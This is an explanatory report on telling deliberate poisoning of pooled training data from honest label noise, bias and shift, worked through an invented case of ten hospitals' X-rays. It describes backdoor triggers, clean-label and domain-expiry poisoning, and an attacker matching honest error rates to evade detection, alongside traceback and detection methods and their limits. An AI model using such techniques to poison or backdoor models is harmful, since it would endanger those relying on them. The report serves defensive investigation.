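# Telling Deliberate Poisoning from Honest Defects in Contributed Training Data

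## The question and the possible causes of a harmful contribution

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data to alter what a machine-learning model does. An honest defect is a harmful flaw in training data that nobody introduced on purpose. Both can produce the same faulty model. When several organisations have supplied the data and the harm is traced to one contributor (an organisation or person whose data went into the shared training set), an investigator has to decide which of the two happened. The answer affects what the other parties may fairly do next. For example, *PoCQ* (2026), a design for shared training, permanently removes a participant only when a common ledger clearly shows a broken rule, and temporarily suspends an institution whose data is merely skewed.

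### How partners train on data they cannot see

Organisations pool data because none of them has enough alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the example of four hospitals that train a diagnostic model on all their patients' health records. Banks might do the same with records of financial crime. Privacy rules keep the partners from reading one another's files freely, so they often copy the data into a secured cloud under a data-use agreement. In federated learning, each partner instead trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to it. Partners can also place the raw data inside protected hardware that releases only the finished model.

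None of this establishes that the records are true. The survey notes that federated learning does not ensure the integrity of contributed data. Protected hardware can certify which organisations contributed and how the training ran, but it cannot detect wrong labels. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes a further safeguard in a system named Cerebro. Each party publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that binds it to its dataset without revealing the data, and must resubmit the dataset if anyone starts an audit after the model behaves abnormally. If a party claims to have lost the data, the others cannot prove otherwise. Even a matching commitment shows only that the data has not changed since the party committed to it, and the data may already have been bad by then.

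Engineers who only want the model to keep working can ignore the cause. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) groups hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging, label-mapping errors and compromised hospitals together as "Byzantine" failures, in which a participant may send anything. But real medical partnerships are small, with two to six institutions in each of the seven datasets of the benchmark Malkani drew on, and partners who wrongly expel an honest contributor can lose accuracy for no benefit. In a set of skin-lesion images where one centre held 53.4 per cent of the training data, losing that centre's honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under several of the protective rules Malkani tested.

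### Honest defects

Label noise means wrong labels that the ordinary labelling process produces, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a small collapsed lung and writes "no finding". Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors among the sources. In the simplest mathematical model, every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. Other models let the rate rise for particular examples or differ between classes, so that sick patients, for instance, receive a wrong label more often than healthy ones. An investigator needs these models because honest errors can cluster without anyone intending it, for example in a type of image that is hard to read.

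Sampling bias arises when the examples do not represent the cases the model will be used on. For example, a hospital might send X-rays mostly from a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy. More data from the same clinic would not correct the bias. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies, distinguishes bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which balances out on average.

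Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from, or one contributor's data, and data from elsewhere. For example, a new scanner may make every image slightly brighter. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025), which describes a model for a rare muscle disease trained on data from an American and a British institution, attributes such differences to imaging protocols, equipment and preprocessing. IC3's guidance calls it crucial to tell shift from poisoning and offers the rule of thumb that slow change suggests shift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule is weak because honest changes can also be abrupt, as in the guidance's own example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, and because a contributor who delivers everything at once leaves no history of change to examine.

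Careless collection covers defects that come from poor gathering or handling, such as when a clerk uploads the same folder of scans twice. These defects are honest because they are unintended, even if someone is to blame for them. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 types of data error and error indicator in database tables, and traces them to ordinary causes such as unanswered questions on a form or sums that mix currencies without conversion. In a data error, the stored value differs from the one it should represent. An error indicator, such as an outlier, only suggests an error, and someone has to judge whether there is one. Carelessness concerns how a defect arose, so it overlaps with the other causes; sloppy labelling, for instance, produces label noise.

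### Forms of poisoning

In the crudest method, an attacker flips labels, for example by marking images of collapsed lungs as "no finding". Such changes can pass for honest mistakes because label errors are common in data from outside sources, as *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) points out. The paper gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's training data so that the model approves their loan. A few changes can be enough. In one test with handwritten digits, relabelling two training images as "4" could make the model read a chosen test image as a "4".

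A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might stamp a small square on some training images and label them all "no finding", so that the trained model gives that label to any image with the square. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 attack that worked this way. A natural backdoor is the same kind of behaviour arising from ordinary data and training, without an attacker. Markers that hospitals place on X-rays have misled a real model in this way.

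In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the examples but leaves their labels correct. The attacker might take correctly labelled X-rays of healthy lungs and change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model learns to classify one particular image of a collapsed lung as healthy. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean such data, explains that inspection misses the poisoning because every altered example matches its label, whereas a flipped label would stand out at once.

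There are few documented attacks, because an attacker needs some control over the training. NIST reports a case at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files from many sources, in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to make the system misclassify that family.

A single noisy label can be identical to a poisoned one. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where a random process decides which examples can be corrupted, from poisoning, where an adversary with a budget of changes chooses them. That choice greatly increases the damage. To make a model wrong on a share ε of all cases, an attacker can pick a group of cases that makes up that share and flip just over half of its labels. A learner that selects whichever rule disagrees least with its training labels then gets the whole group wrong, although the attacker has changed only slightly more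 than ε/2 of the data. An error of 10 per cent therefore takes a little over 5 per cent of the labels. If 5 per cent of labels were flipped uniformly at random, the majority would stay correct in every sizeable group, and with enough examples the learner would still find the right rule. Diochnos proves this for one simple family of yes-or-no functions, so the exact figure does not carry over to an image model, but flipping most of the labels in a small group may well work there too.

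### A ladder of fault

Much of what people do to data is neither "honest" nor "poisoned". *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025) describes applicants who inflate their income, members of minorities who mask an attribute because they fear discrimination, and people who enter 0 for blood pressure because they would rather not say. Someone who enters 0 does so on purpose but may have no interest in any model. Diochnos's scheme also includes a hybrid, "malicious classification noise", in which an adversary chooses labels, but only for examples selected at random. A resentful annotator who labels whatever images arrive would fit this category.

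Two more terms help describe this middle ground. Tampering is any deliberate change to the data, whoever made it. Fabrication is inventing data on purpose, usually for pay or convenience, without intending to affect the model's behaviour. The possible causes can then be put in a rough order.

| Degree of fault | What sets it apart | Example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | A careful, competent contributor would have made it too | The collapsed lung is too small for a radiologist to see |
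| Carelessness | The contributor missed a risk that a competent one would have noticed | Nobody checks the software that turns written reports into labels |
| Recklessness | The contributor saw the risk and went ahead | A data manager reads a warning about wrong labels and sends the files anyway |
| Fabrication for gain | Someone invents data to earn money or save effort | An annotator on piece rates enters "no finding" without opening the images |
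| Deliberate alteration for privacy or protest | Someone changes data to protect people or to make a point | A clerk paints over the patients' names |
| Poisoning meant to harm | Someone changes data so that the model will fail the people who rely on it | A saboteur relabels collapsed lungs so that the model will miss them |

The ladder ranks fault, not damage. A careless export can spoil more labels than a saboteur would risk changing. The order of the middle rungs is also open to dispute. A clerk who hides names to protect patients probably deserves less blame than a manager who ignored a warning, although only the clerk altered any data. Protest is hard to place too, because someone who openly corrupts data to stop a model from using it is targeting the model, and so is poisoning it, but may not wish to harm any patient. Courts and professional bodies have their own definitions of recklessness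 and intent, and an investigator who reports to one of them has to use its wording.

### Who did it, and what they meant

"The hospital poisoned the data" combines two claims, that someone deliberately corrupted the data and that the hospital was responsible. Evidence for the first may not identify who did it. An organisation is responsible when the people who run it order or approve the change. A single employee may also act alone; Abdelmaksoud and colleagues mention insiders who alter a colleague's performance ratings to harm that colleague. An intruder may gain access to the files on a hospital's server. Or the data may have been changed before the hospital received it, and passed on by a supplier such as a labelling firm or the publisher of a public dataset.

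An attacker can sometimes cheaply tamper with data before a contributor collects it. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. *SAGE* cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M this way. IC3 estimates that enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for another collection, COYO-700M. A contributor who downloaded such images in good faith would pass on data that someone else had poisoned.

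One incident can involve several degrees of fault. If an intruder poisons a hospital's files through an account that still has its factory password, the intruder meant harm and the hospital was careless.

Intent here means aiming to affect the model, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as money or revenge. Knowing that the effect is likely is not the same as intending it. An annotator who enters "no finding" without reading the case may know that this will make the model worse, but would be just as content if it didn't. A useful test is whether the person would consider the act a failure if it left the model unchanged. A saboteur would, but the annotator, who is paid either way, would not. The annotator's knowledge still counts against them and may amount to recklessness about the patients.

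An investigator cannot infer that aim from the size of a change or its effect. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues illustrate this with census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Swapping two digits in one man's capital gains, from 2,635 to 6,235, looks like a typing error but flips the prediction. Raising another man's education from high school to a doctorate and changing his country from Mexico to the United States looks deliberate but leaves the prediction unchanged. The researchers introduced both errors themselves, in records the model was classifying rather than records used to train it. The difficulty can only grow with training data, because many records affect the model together.

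### The hospital case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Ten hospitals pool 200,000 chest X-rays to train a model that picks out abnormal scans. Once in use, the model misses collapsed lungs when a small bright marker appears in one corner of the image. An investigator uses traceback, a family of methods for identifying which training data or contributors caused a given output, and traces the failure to Hospital C. Hospital C contributed 20,000 of the 200,000 images. Of these, 800 have the marker, and 780 of those are labeled "no finding".

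The 800 images make up only 0.4 per cent of the pool, but 780 of them (97.5 per cent) are labelled clear. A model can easily learn from them to associate the marker with a clear scan, whether or not the labels are correct. Nobody has yet compared the 780 labels with the source records, which are the original scans and reports from which Hospital C made its training examples. Several explanations fit what the investigator knows so far.

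- The marker belongs to one machine in a screening clinic where nearly everyone is healthy. The labels are right, and sampling bias has produced a natural backdoor. It does harm at other hospitals, where a similar marker appears on emergency patients.
- The labels are wrong because the software that reads written reports cannot handle those from one department and falls back on "no finding". The marker merely shows which department took the image. Whether this was unavoidable, careless or reckless depends on who could have noticed the fault, and who did.
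- An annotator on piece rates passed a whole batch without looking, and the marker happens to identify the batch.
- A clerk covered patients' names with a bright block before the export, on a set of scans that were mostly normal anyway.
- Someone planted the marker as a trigger, either on scans of collapsed lungs with false labels or on healthy scans with true ones.

If someone did plant a trigger, it could have been the management of Hospital C, a member of its staff, an intruder, or the firm that supplies its imaging software. The 20 marked images with other labels do not show whether someone planted one. They could come from the few sick patients at a clinic where most patients are healthy, or a saboteur could have included them to make the other marked images look natural.

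## What a trace and the data alone cannot settle

A trace that ends at Hospital C shows that the hospital's images helped produce the failure. Every explanation listed above predicts that result, so the trace cannot distinguish between them. Traceback measures influence on the model, not intent, and a close look at the images and labels may not reveal intent either.

### How traceback assigns influence

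Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The loss for an input and a label is lower the more confidently the model gives that label to that input. If the finished model calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung "no finding", the loss for that image and label must have fallen during training. An influence score divides that fall among the contributors.

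Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, built such a score into a method named FLForensics. It is meant for federated learning. The server that coordinates the training saves the shared model and the changes that each contributor sends, called updates, at regular checkpoints, by default every ten rounds. After a failure it takes the misclassified input x and the wrong label y, and computes for each contributor i:

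sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

Here wₜ is the shared model at checkpoint t, gᵢₜ is the update that contributor i sent, and αₜ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. An update that points the opposite way makes the wrong answer more likely, and the minus sign gives it a positive score. The formula is approximate because it treats the loss as linear over each step and each update as the only one in its round.

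Honest contributors can also score high. A hospital where nearly every patient is healthy sends updates that push the model towards "no finding" for any image, including the one that failed. Jia and colleagues simulated 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, who held shares of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under a common backdoor attack, a version of the method that used this score alone wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest contributors (12.5 per cent).

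FLForensics adds a comparison score. The server repeats the calculation with an unrelated input, usually random noise, paired with the same wrong label. A contributor with many examples of that label makes the model more likely to assign it to noise as well, so both scores are high. A poisoner's updates mostly affect inputs that contain the trigger, so the comparison score stays low. FLForensics groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average score on the failed input (the failure score) is positive. It then flags any group whose ratio of comparison score to failure score is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together. In the same CIFAR-10 test, this method found all 20 attackers and flagged nobody else.

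The comparison score protects a hospital that has many healthy patients, but not if those patients share a marker. Suppose that Hospital C's marker does belong to a screening clinic and that all 780 "no finding" labels are true. Those images affect how the model treats the marker but have little effect on how it treats random noise. Hospital C would then have a high failure score and a low comparison score, which is the profile of an attacker. The argument still holds though the ten hospitals pooled images, not updates, because Jia and colleagues also apply the method to pooled data by treating each training example as a contributor.

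Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, use a similar score for partners who train under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read. UTrace compares the gradient for each training example z with the gradient for the failed input ẑ:

I(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇ℓ(wₜ; z), ∇ℓ(wₜ; ẑ))

The learning rate is ηₜ. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so an example scores high if learning from it also teaches the model the mistake. A data owner's score is the average over its k highest-scoring examples, because an average over all its examples could hide a small poisoned share. Setting k = 32 worked well in several tests. At Hospital C, 4 per cent of the images have the marker, but the 32 highest-scoring images would probably all have it.

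UTrace assumes that harmless data do not align with the failed input closely enough to reduce its loss, so any examples that do must be poisoned. Rose and colleagues call this assumption exceedingly general, and it does place few restrictions on the form of an attack, but it excludes natural backdoors. The clinic's X-rays would be harmless in the sense that every label is right, yet they would align with the failed input because they caused the failure.

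An investigator can test cause more directly by retraining the model without the suspect data. Jia and colleagues did this after one attack for which FLForensics had found most of the attackers, and the attack's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent. But removal can mislead when several contributors supplied the same pattern. Rose and colleagues show that in an idealised setting the test fails completely once an attacker has copied the poison into two owners' datasets, because either copy is enough to sustain the behaviour. The same would hold for an honest defect. If a second hospital used the same model of scanner as Hospital C, removing only Hospital C's images might leave the failure in place, and the investigator could wrongly rule them out as a cause.

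### Where the word "malicious" comes from

Both methods start by assuming an attack. Jia and colleagues use a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, in which an attacker has poisoned the training and someone has already identified an input the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. Its "malicious clients" may be fake participants or genuine ones that the attacker has compromised, so even a correct result could identify the victim of an intrusion.

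Jia and colleagues' formal definition of poisoning refers to what malicious contributors aim to do, but the inequalities in their proofs describe only effects. At each checkpoint, a malicious update must leave the loss on the failed input no higher than an honest update would, and the loss on the unrelated input no lower. They prove that the two scores separate contributors who fit this description from those who do not. But a clinic with an unlucky marker can also fit it. The scores are therefore evidence about cause, and the label "malicious" is correct only if the threat model is correct.

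This matters in practice because FLForensics nearly always flags somebody. Its threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, and at least one group must lie at or below that average. If only one group has a positive failure score, the method flags it automatically. In experiments where the trigger was a square of 2 by 2 pixels, the attack had almost no effect, and FLForensics missed all the attackers and flagged 12.5 per cent of the honest contributors. With a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the attack worked on 14.2 per cent of inputs, and the method made no mistakes. The method is reliable when an attack has succeeded, but an investigator still has to find out whether one has.

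Jia and colleagues ran one test that included errors no attacker had caused, using 50 misclassified inputs that the attacker had targeted and 50 that the attacker had not. Their rule treated an error as ordinary if, in every group with a positive failure score, the two scores were within a factor of five of each other. It correctly classified 96 per cent of the attacker's targets and 98 per cent of the ordinary errors. The rule is useful for ruling out the ordinary errors that any model makes. It probably would not help with Hospital C, because it tests whether the influence is specific to the failed input, and a natural backdoor's influence is also specific.

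Rose and colleagues are more concerned about wrongful blame, warning that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners. They require a traceback service to recognise failures that are ordinary model errors. To set thresholds for their tool, UTrace, they trained models on clean data, collected the mistakes those models made, and allowed a false positive rate of only 0.1 per cent on them. UTrace still caught over 95 per cent of the malicious owners when the attack used a visible trigger and dirty labels. Against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, it caught a lone malicious owner half the time and caught none when four acted together.

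The 0.1 per cent figure does not apply to a case like Hospital C's. In the main experiments, ten owners held almost the same mix of labels, so the threshold reflects how often UTrace flags an owner whose data resemble everyone else's. The investigator needs the rate for honest owners whose data differ from the rest, which these experiments barely tested.

More recent work has the same gap. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure suggestions from a code-completion model back to files in its training data. Its system, CodeTracer, has a language model describe the unsafe behaviour, retrieves 500 similar files, and asks the language model whether each file expresses the same behaviour. A "yes" marks the file as backdoored. CodeTracer would presumably also mark a file in which a programmer had innocently written the same insecure line. Gao and colleagues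 acknowledge that bad completions can have other causes, such as unbalanced data, but restrict their study to backdoors.

A tiny error rate can also produce many false accusations. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The attacker had planted only 20 files, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean.

Rose and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, also assume that whoever reports a failure is honest. Someone who wanted to incriminate a contributor could stage or invent a failure. Before relying on a trace, an investigator should therefore reproduce the failure independently, on images the person who reported it did not choose.

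### Planted triggers and natural features

Studying the marked images alone may not settle the matter. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where an analyst knows roughly what the uncorrupted data should look like, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs or X-rays. Without one, a red square that occurs in 1 per cent of the images and predicts the label "dog" looks like any of the many rare but informative features in honest data.

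Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate this with a trigger that looks natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and every label was correct, so it is hard to say why a detector should reject them.

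Their other example involves no tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained normally on ImageNet answer "tennis ball", which is one of the ImageNet classes. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. Someone who wants to fool the model can use the tennis ball in the same way as the deliberately planted hat.

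Every defence must therefore make an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify the ones behind existing methods.

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence makes the clusters overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The attacker uses something larger but plausible, such as a hat |
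| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Carefully made clean-label examples do improve it |
| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. To measure the strength of a red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a detector to pick out the weaker one. The assumption suits an engineer, who wants to remove whatever makes the model easiest to manipulate, but it is less useful to an investigator because the strongest feature may be one that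 nobody planted.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples but do not prove that every trigger can pass for a natural feature. A clumsy saboteur may leave signs of editing. The argument also does not cover evidence from outside the dataset, such as source records that show whether the marker was on the original scan.

Natural backdoors are also common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing computer programs. The search software adjusts a candidate trigger until it changes the model's answer on most inputs, and it rejects image triggers larger than those used in known attacks. It found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In one image model, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture led to the same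 wrong answer for 93.82 per cent of 50,000 test photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a text model's verdict on 90 per cent of them.

Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. Triggers they built against three models also worked on five others with different designs but the same training data, mostly with success rates above 70 per cent. An investigator could therefore trace a natural backdoor to particular data, as they could a planted one.

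The researchers also ran three existing scanners, which are programs that look for planted triggers. The scanners found only 24, 53 and 65 of the natural backdoors, so they miss most of these weaknesses. The hits are more worrying for an investigator, because if nobody tampered with the downloaded models, as Tao and colleagues assume, anyone who treated a scanner's finding as proof of an attack would have been wrong up to 65 times.

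Tao and colleagues establish that a working trigger is weak evidence of planting. Their figure of 315 does not measure how often ordinary data lead to failures like Hospital C's, because they constructed their triggers by deliberate search, and many of the patterns would hardly ever appear in normal use.

One of their results might help a little. STRIP, a test that overlays other pictures on a suspect input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, is effective against planted triggers. But it kept its miss rate below 20 per cent in only 3 of 20 models when tested on natural patch triggers that worked on every class. A trigger that STRIP detects may therefore be somewhat more likely to be planted. This clue is weakest when the attacker has chosen something the model would learn about anyway, such as a marker that many hospitals use.

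### When honest contributors differ

Engineers who only want to protect the model face a related limit, because they too must decide how much weight to give a contributor who differs from the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) analyses training in which honest contributors hold different data and some participants may send anything. Its guarantee leaves an error that more rounds of training do not remove and that grows with δζ², where δ is the share of participants who may misbehave and ζ² measures how much the honest ones differ.

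A better proof could not remove the leftover term from the guarantee, because some error of this size is unavoidable, as a small example shows. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for the data of nine hospitals and 10 for the data of a tenth. The best shared value is the average, 1, if all ten are honest, but 0 if the tenth is malicious. The learner receives the same data in both cases and has to choose one value, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

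The same argument works in general. Suppose a share δ of contributors ask for the value a and everyone else asks for 0. The right answer is δa if all are honest and 0 if the minority is malicious, so any single answer is off by at least δa/2 in one of the two cases. When all are honest, their spread is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a². Substituting for a gives a squared error of at least δζ²/4. Larger samples from the same contributors would not lower this bound, because the uncertainty is about which contributors to believe.

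Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, which averages contributions in small random groups before combining them. This tends to reduce the differences between honest contributors, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing cannot guarantee any reduction in the worst case. Bucketing also multiplies the malicious share of the inputs to the final combination by the group size if each malicious contributor lands in a different group.

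### A ceiling on any test of the data

Similar reasoning limits how well any test can identify attackers from their data. Let P be the probability distribution of the datasets that honest contributors submit, and Q the distribution of those that attackers submit. A test amounts to a set A of possible datasets that lead to an accusation. Its false-accusation rate is P(A), and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

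TV(P, Q) = max |Q(S) − P(S)|, over all sets S

The test's own set A is one of these sets, so Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the distance. Rearranged, this gives the ceiling:

detection rate ≤ false-accusation rate + TV(P, Q)

The distance between honest and malicious data runs from 0, when they look exactly alike, to 1, when they never overlap. If it is 0.3 and the investigator tolerates 1 per cent false accusations, the test can catch at most 31 per cent of attackers. Better software cannot exceed this limit using the same data. Randomising the decision does not help either, because a randomised test is a mixture of fixed tests, each subject to the same limit.

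Real tests may do far worse than the ceiling. If the only visible difference is a single property, present in 35 per cent of honest datasets and 65 per cent of malicious ones, the distance is again 0.3. An investigator who accused every contributor with the property would accuse 35 per cent of the honest ones. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the investigator could accuse only one in 35 of those with the property, chosen at random, and would catch less than 2 per cent of attackers.

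The bound also depends on whom P includes. P has to cover honest contributors with defective data, since an investigator is likely to accuse them by mistake. A test that flags 1 per cent of clean datasets may flag a much larger share of datasets from clinics with odd markers or faulty export software. Ten hospitals are far too few to show the full range of honest defects, so nobody could calculate the distance for the X-ray case, and the value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

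Attackers can choose Q. A saboteur at Hospital C could relabel only the faint collapsed lungs that tired radiologists miss anyway, at about the rate they miss them. The distance would then be close to zero, and a test would catch attackers hardly more often than it accused innocent people. But such a saboteur would also do little more damage than tired radiologists do. To get a larger or more precise effect, an attacker usually has to depart from the patterns of honest error, and an investigator can look for that departure.

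### The claim of provable detection

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this by claiming that any effective poisoning of a dataset can be detected. The proof uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input rather than a single label.

For each candidate label, the method measures how badly the input with that label fits a dataset. The label's p-value is the share of examples in the dataset that fit at least as badly. Labels with a p-value above a threshold ε form the prediction set. The test builds two prediction sets for the same input, one with data known to be clean and one with the suspect data, and raises an alarm if the sets have no label in common.

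Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective if, for an input with the trigger, the prediction set from the clean data excludes the attacker's label and the set from the poisoned data contains only that label. The two sets then cannot overlap. If the datasets were independent and met the method's other conditions, the chance of no overlap would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75 per cent for ε = 0.05. An effective attack repeatedly produces sets that don't overlap, which makes the attack detectable.

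The test performed well in experiments. On CIFAR-10, with enough poison for the attack to succeed every time, it missed 1.2 per cent of inputs containing the trigger and raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean ones. For Witches' Brew, which succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, the miss and false-alarm rates were 9 and 3 per cent.

The guarantee depends on conditions that a dispute between contributors may not meet. The investigator needs reference data known to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much is enough. They have in mind a dataset that was once clean and that an attacker may have altered since, but a hospital's first delivery has no earlier version.

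The clean data must also be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the examples would not change their probability. Each example on its own must therefore have the same distribution. Honest distribution shift breaks this condition, so a change of scanner or patients could set off the alarm with no attacker involved. The false-alarm rates above don't measure how often this would happen, because they come from clean images of the same kind as the reference data.

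The definition of an effective attack, like the one in FLForensics, concerns how the data affect predictions, without reference to anyone's intent. Esfandiari and colleagues also note that their framework does not directly cover attacks that add new examples to a dataset, and that they have not ruled out poison with the same distribution as clean data.

The theorem is compatible with the ceiling because the two results compare different things. An attack that reliably changes a model's answers must make the data differ from clean data, and Esfandiari and colleagues show how to exploit that difference. But an investigator who already has a harmful dataset needs to separate poison from honest defects, which can change the model's answers just as much.

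At Hospital C the test would very likely raise an alarm. The other nine hospitals' 180,000 images could serve as the reference, if someone could vouch for them. For an X-ray of a collapsed lung with the marker in its corner, the reference images would probably support the label "abnormal", and the full pool would support "no finding". The two sets of supported labels would not overlap, whether Hospital C had a saboteur, faulty export software or a screening clinic with correct labels.

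## Testing the honest explanations

An investigator can test the innocent explanations even if the data do not reveal what anyone intended, because each explanation has consequences that can be checked. If tired radiologists caused the errors, they should have missed small collapsed lungs more often than large ones. If a program caused them, running it again should reproduce them. An explanation that fails its test cannot account for all the errors, but passing shows only that it is possible, since a saboteur can imitate an honest defect.

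### Relabelling blind

The investigator first has to find out which labels are wrong. Several radiologists read a sample of the contributor's images again without seeing its labels. They also should not know which hospital an image came from, so the sample needs images from other contributors. For Hospital C, someone should also cover the corner where the marker appears, on every image. The investigator must pick images without regard to their existing labels, because a sample of only "no finding" images would show how many of those labels are wrong, but not what share of all collapsed lungs the hospital mislabelled.

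The investigator also needs to define "wrong" in advance. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) points out that some examples have no single right label. If an image's true label is "clear" with 99 per cent probability and "abnormal" with 1 per cent, it is debatable whether "abnormal" is a mistake. The paper counts a label as wrong when its probability, given the image, is below a chosen threshold. With five readers, for instance, a label might count as wrong if at most one of them agrees with it.

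The results go into a noise table, which researchers call a noise transition matrix:

T(i, j) = P(given label i | true label j)

With two labels, the table has four entries, two of which are error rates. One is the share of collapsed lungs labelled "no finding", and the other is the share of other images labelled as collapsed lungs. Under uniform noise, where every label flips with the same probability, the two rates are equal. George and colleagues note that the table can vary between examples. An average over all of Hospital C's images could therefore hide a problem in a small group, so the investigator should make one table for the marked images and another for the rest.

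In the invented case, the readers find a collapsed lung in 120 of the 800 marked images. Hospital C had labelled 100 of those 120 (83 per cent) "no finding". The readers also find a collapsed lung in 200 unmarked images from the same hospital, which had labelled 16 of them (8 per cent) "no finding".

Uniform noise at 8 per cent would spoil about 10 of the 120 labels, and the chance that it would spoil 100 or more is below 1 in 10⁸⁷. The 8 per cent is only an estimate, based on 16 errors in 200, but the true rate is unlikely to be much above 13 per cent. Even that rate would spoil only about 16 of the 120 labels, so uniform noise can be rejected as the explanation.

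The same count weakens three of the other explanations. A screening clinic that labelled every scan correctly would not have produced 100 wrong labels, and it would be unlikely to see 120 collapsed lungs in 800 scans. A clerk who covered patients' names might explain the marker but not the wrong labels. An annotator who passed the whole batch without looking would have mislabelled all 120, so the 20 correct labels need another explanation, such as a colleague who checked part of the batch.

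Those 20 are also the only marked images not labelled "no finding". The remaining 680 show no collapsed lung, and Hospital C labelled them all "no finding". Every error therefore labels a collapsed lung as "no finding".

Other contributors' tables provide a baseline. If the other nine hospitals also mislabel about 8 per cent of their collapsed lungs, Hospital C's everyday labelling is normal and the problem is confined to the marked images. If several hospitals mislabel most of the collapsed lungs photographed by one model of machine, there is much less reason to suspect anyone at Hospital C.

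### Whether the errors fall on hard cases

People make most of their mistakes on images that are hard to classify. Diochnos describes a model called Massart noise, in which the error rate can be higher for some examples but always stays below a fixed bound of less than one half. Under this model, most of the labels in any large group of images should still be right.

To test whether radiologists overlooked the collapsed lungs, the investigator grades each collapse by difficulty, using a measure that does not depend on the hospital's label, such as the width of the air gap beside the lung. If they did overlook them, the error rate should rise as the gap narrows. The 83 per cent error rate on the marked images already breaks the Massart bound, but real readers might miss more than half of a set of very faint collapses, so the investigator should still check whether the 100 mislabelled ones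 are faint. If they include large collapses that every reader on the panel saw at once, that refutes the misreading explanation.

Software can produce error rates this high without deliberate poisoning. Diochnos explains that in models where the error rate differs between classes, the two rates typically have to add up to less than 1, so one of them can exceed one half. Diochnos gives the example of a dataset partly labelled by an earlier model, which may be wrong more than half the time in some part of the data. Hospital C's marked images fit this pattern, with error rates of 83 per cent for collapsed lungs and zero for everything else.

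### Errors at random and not at random

Once the investigator knows which labels are wrong, the next step is to find out what the errors depend on. Statisticians sort missing values into three categories that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *CURED*, apply the same scheme to errors of any sort in a table:

- **Errors completely at random** do not depend on the data at all. A clerk's finger may slip on any record.
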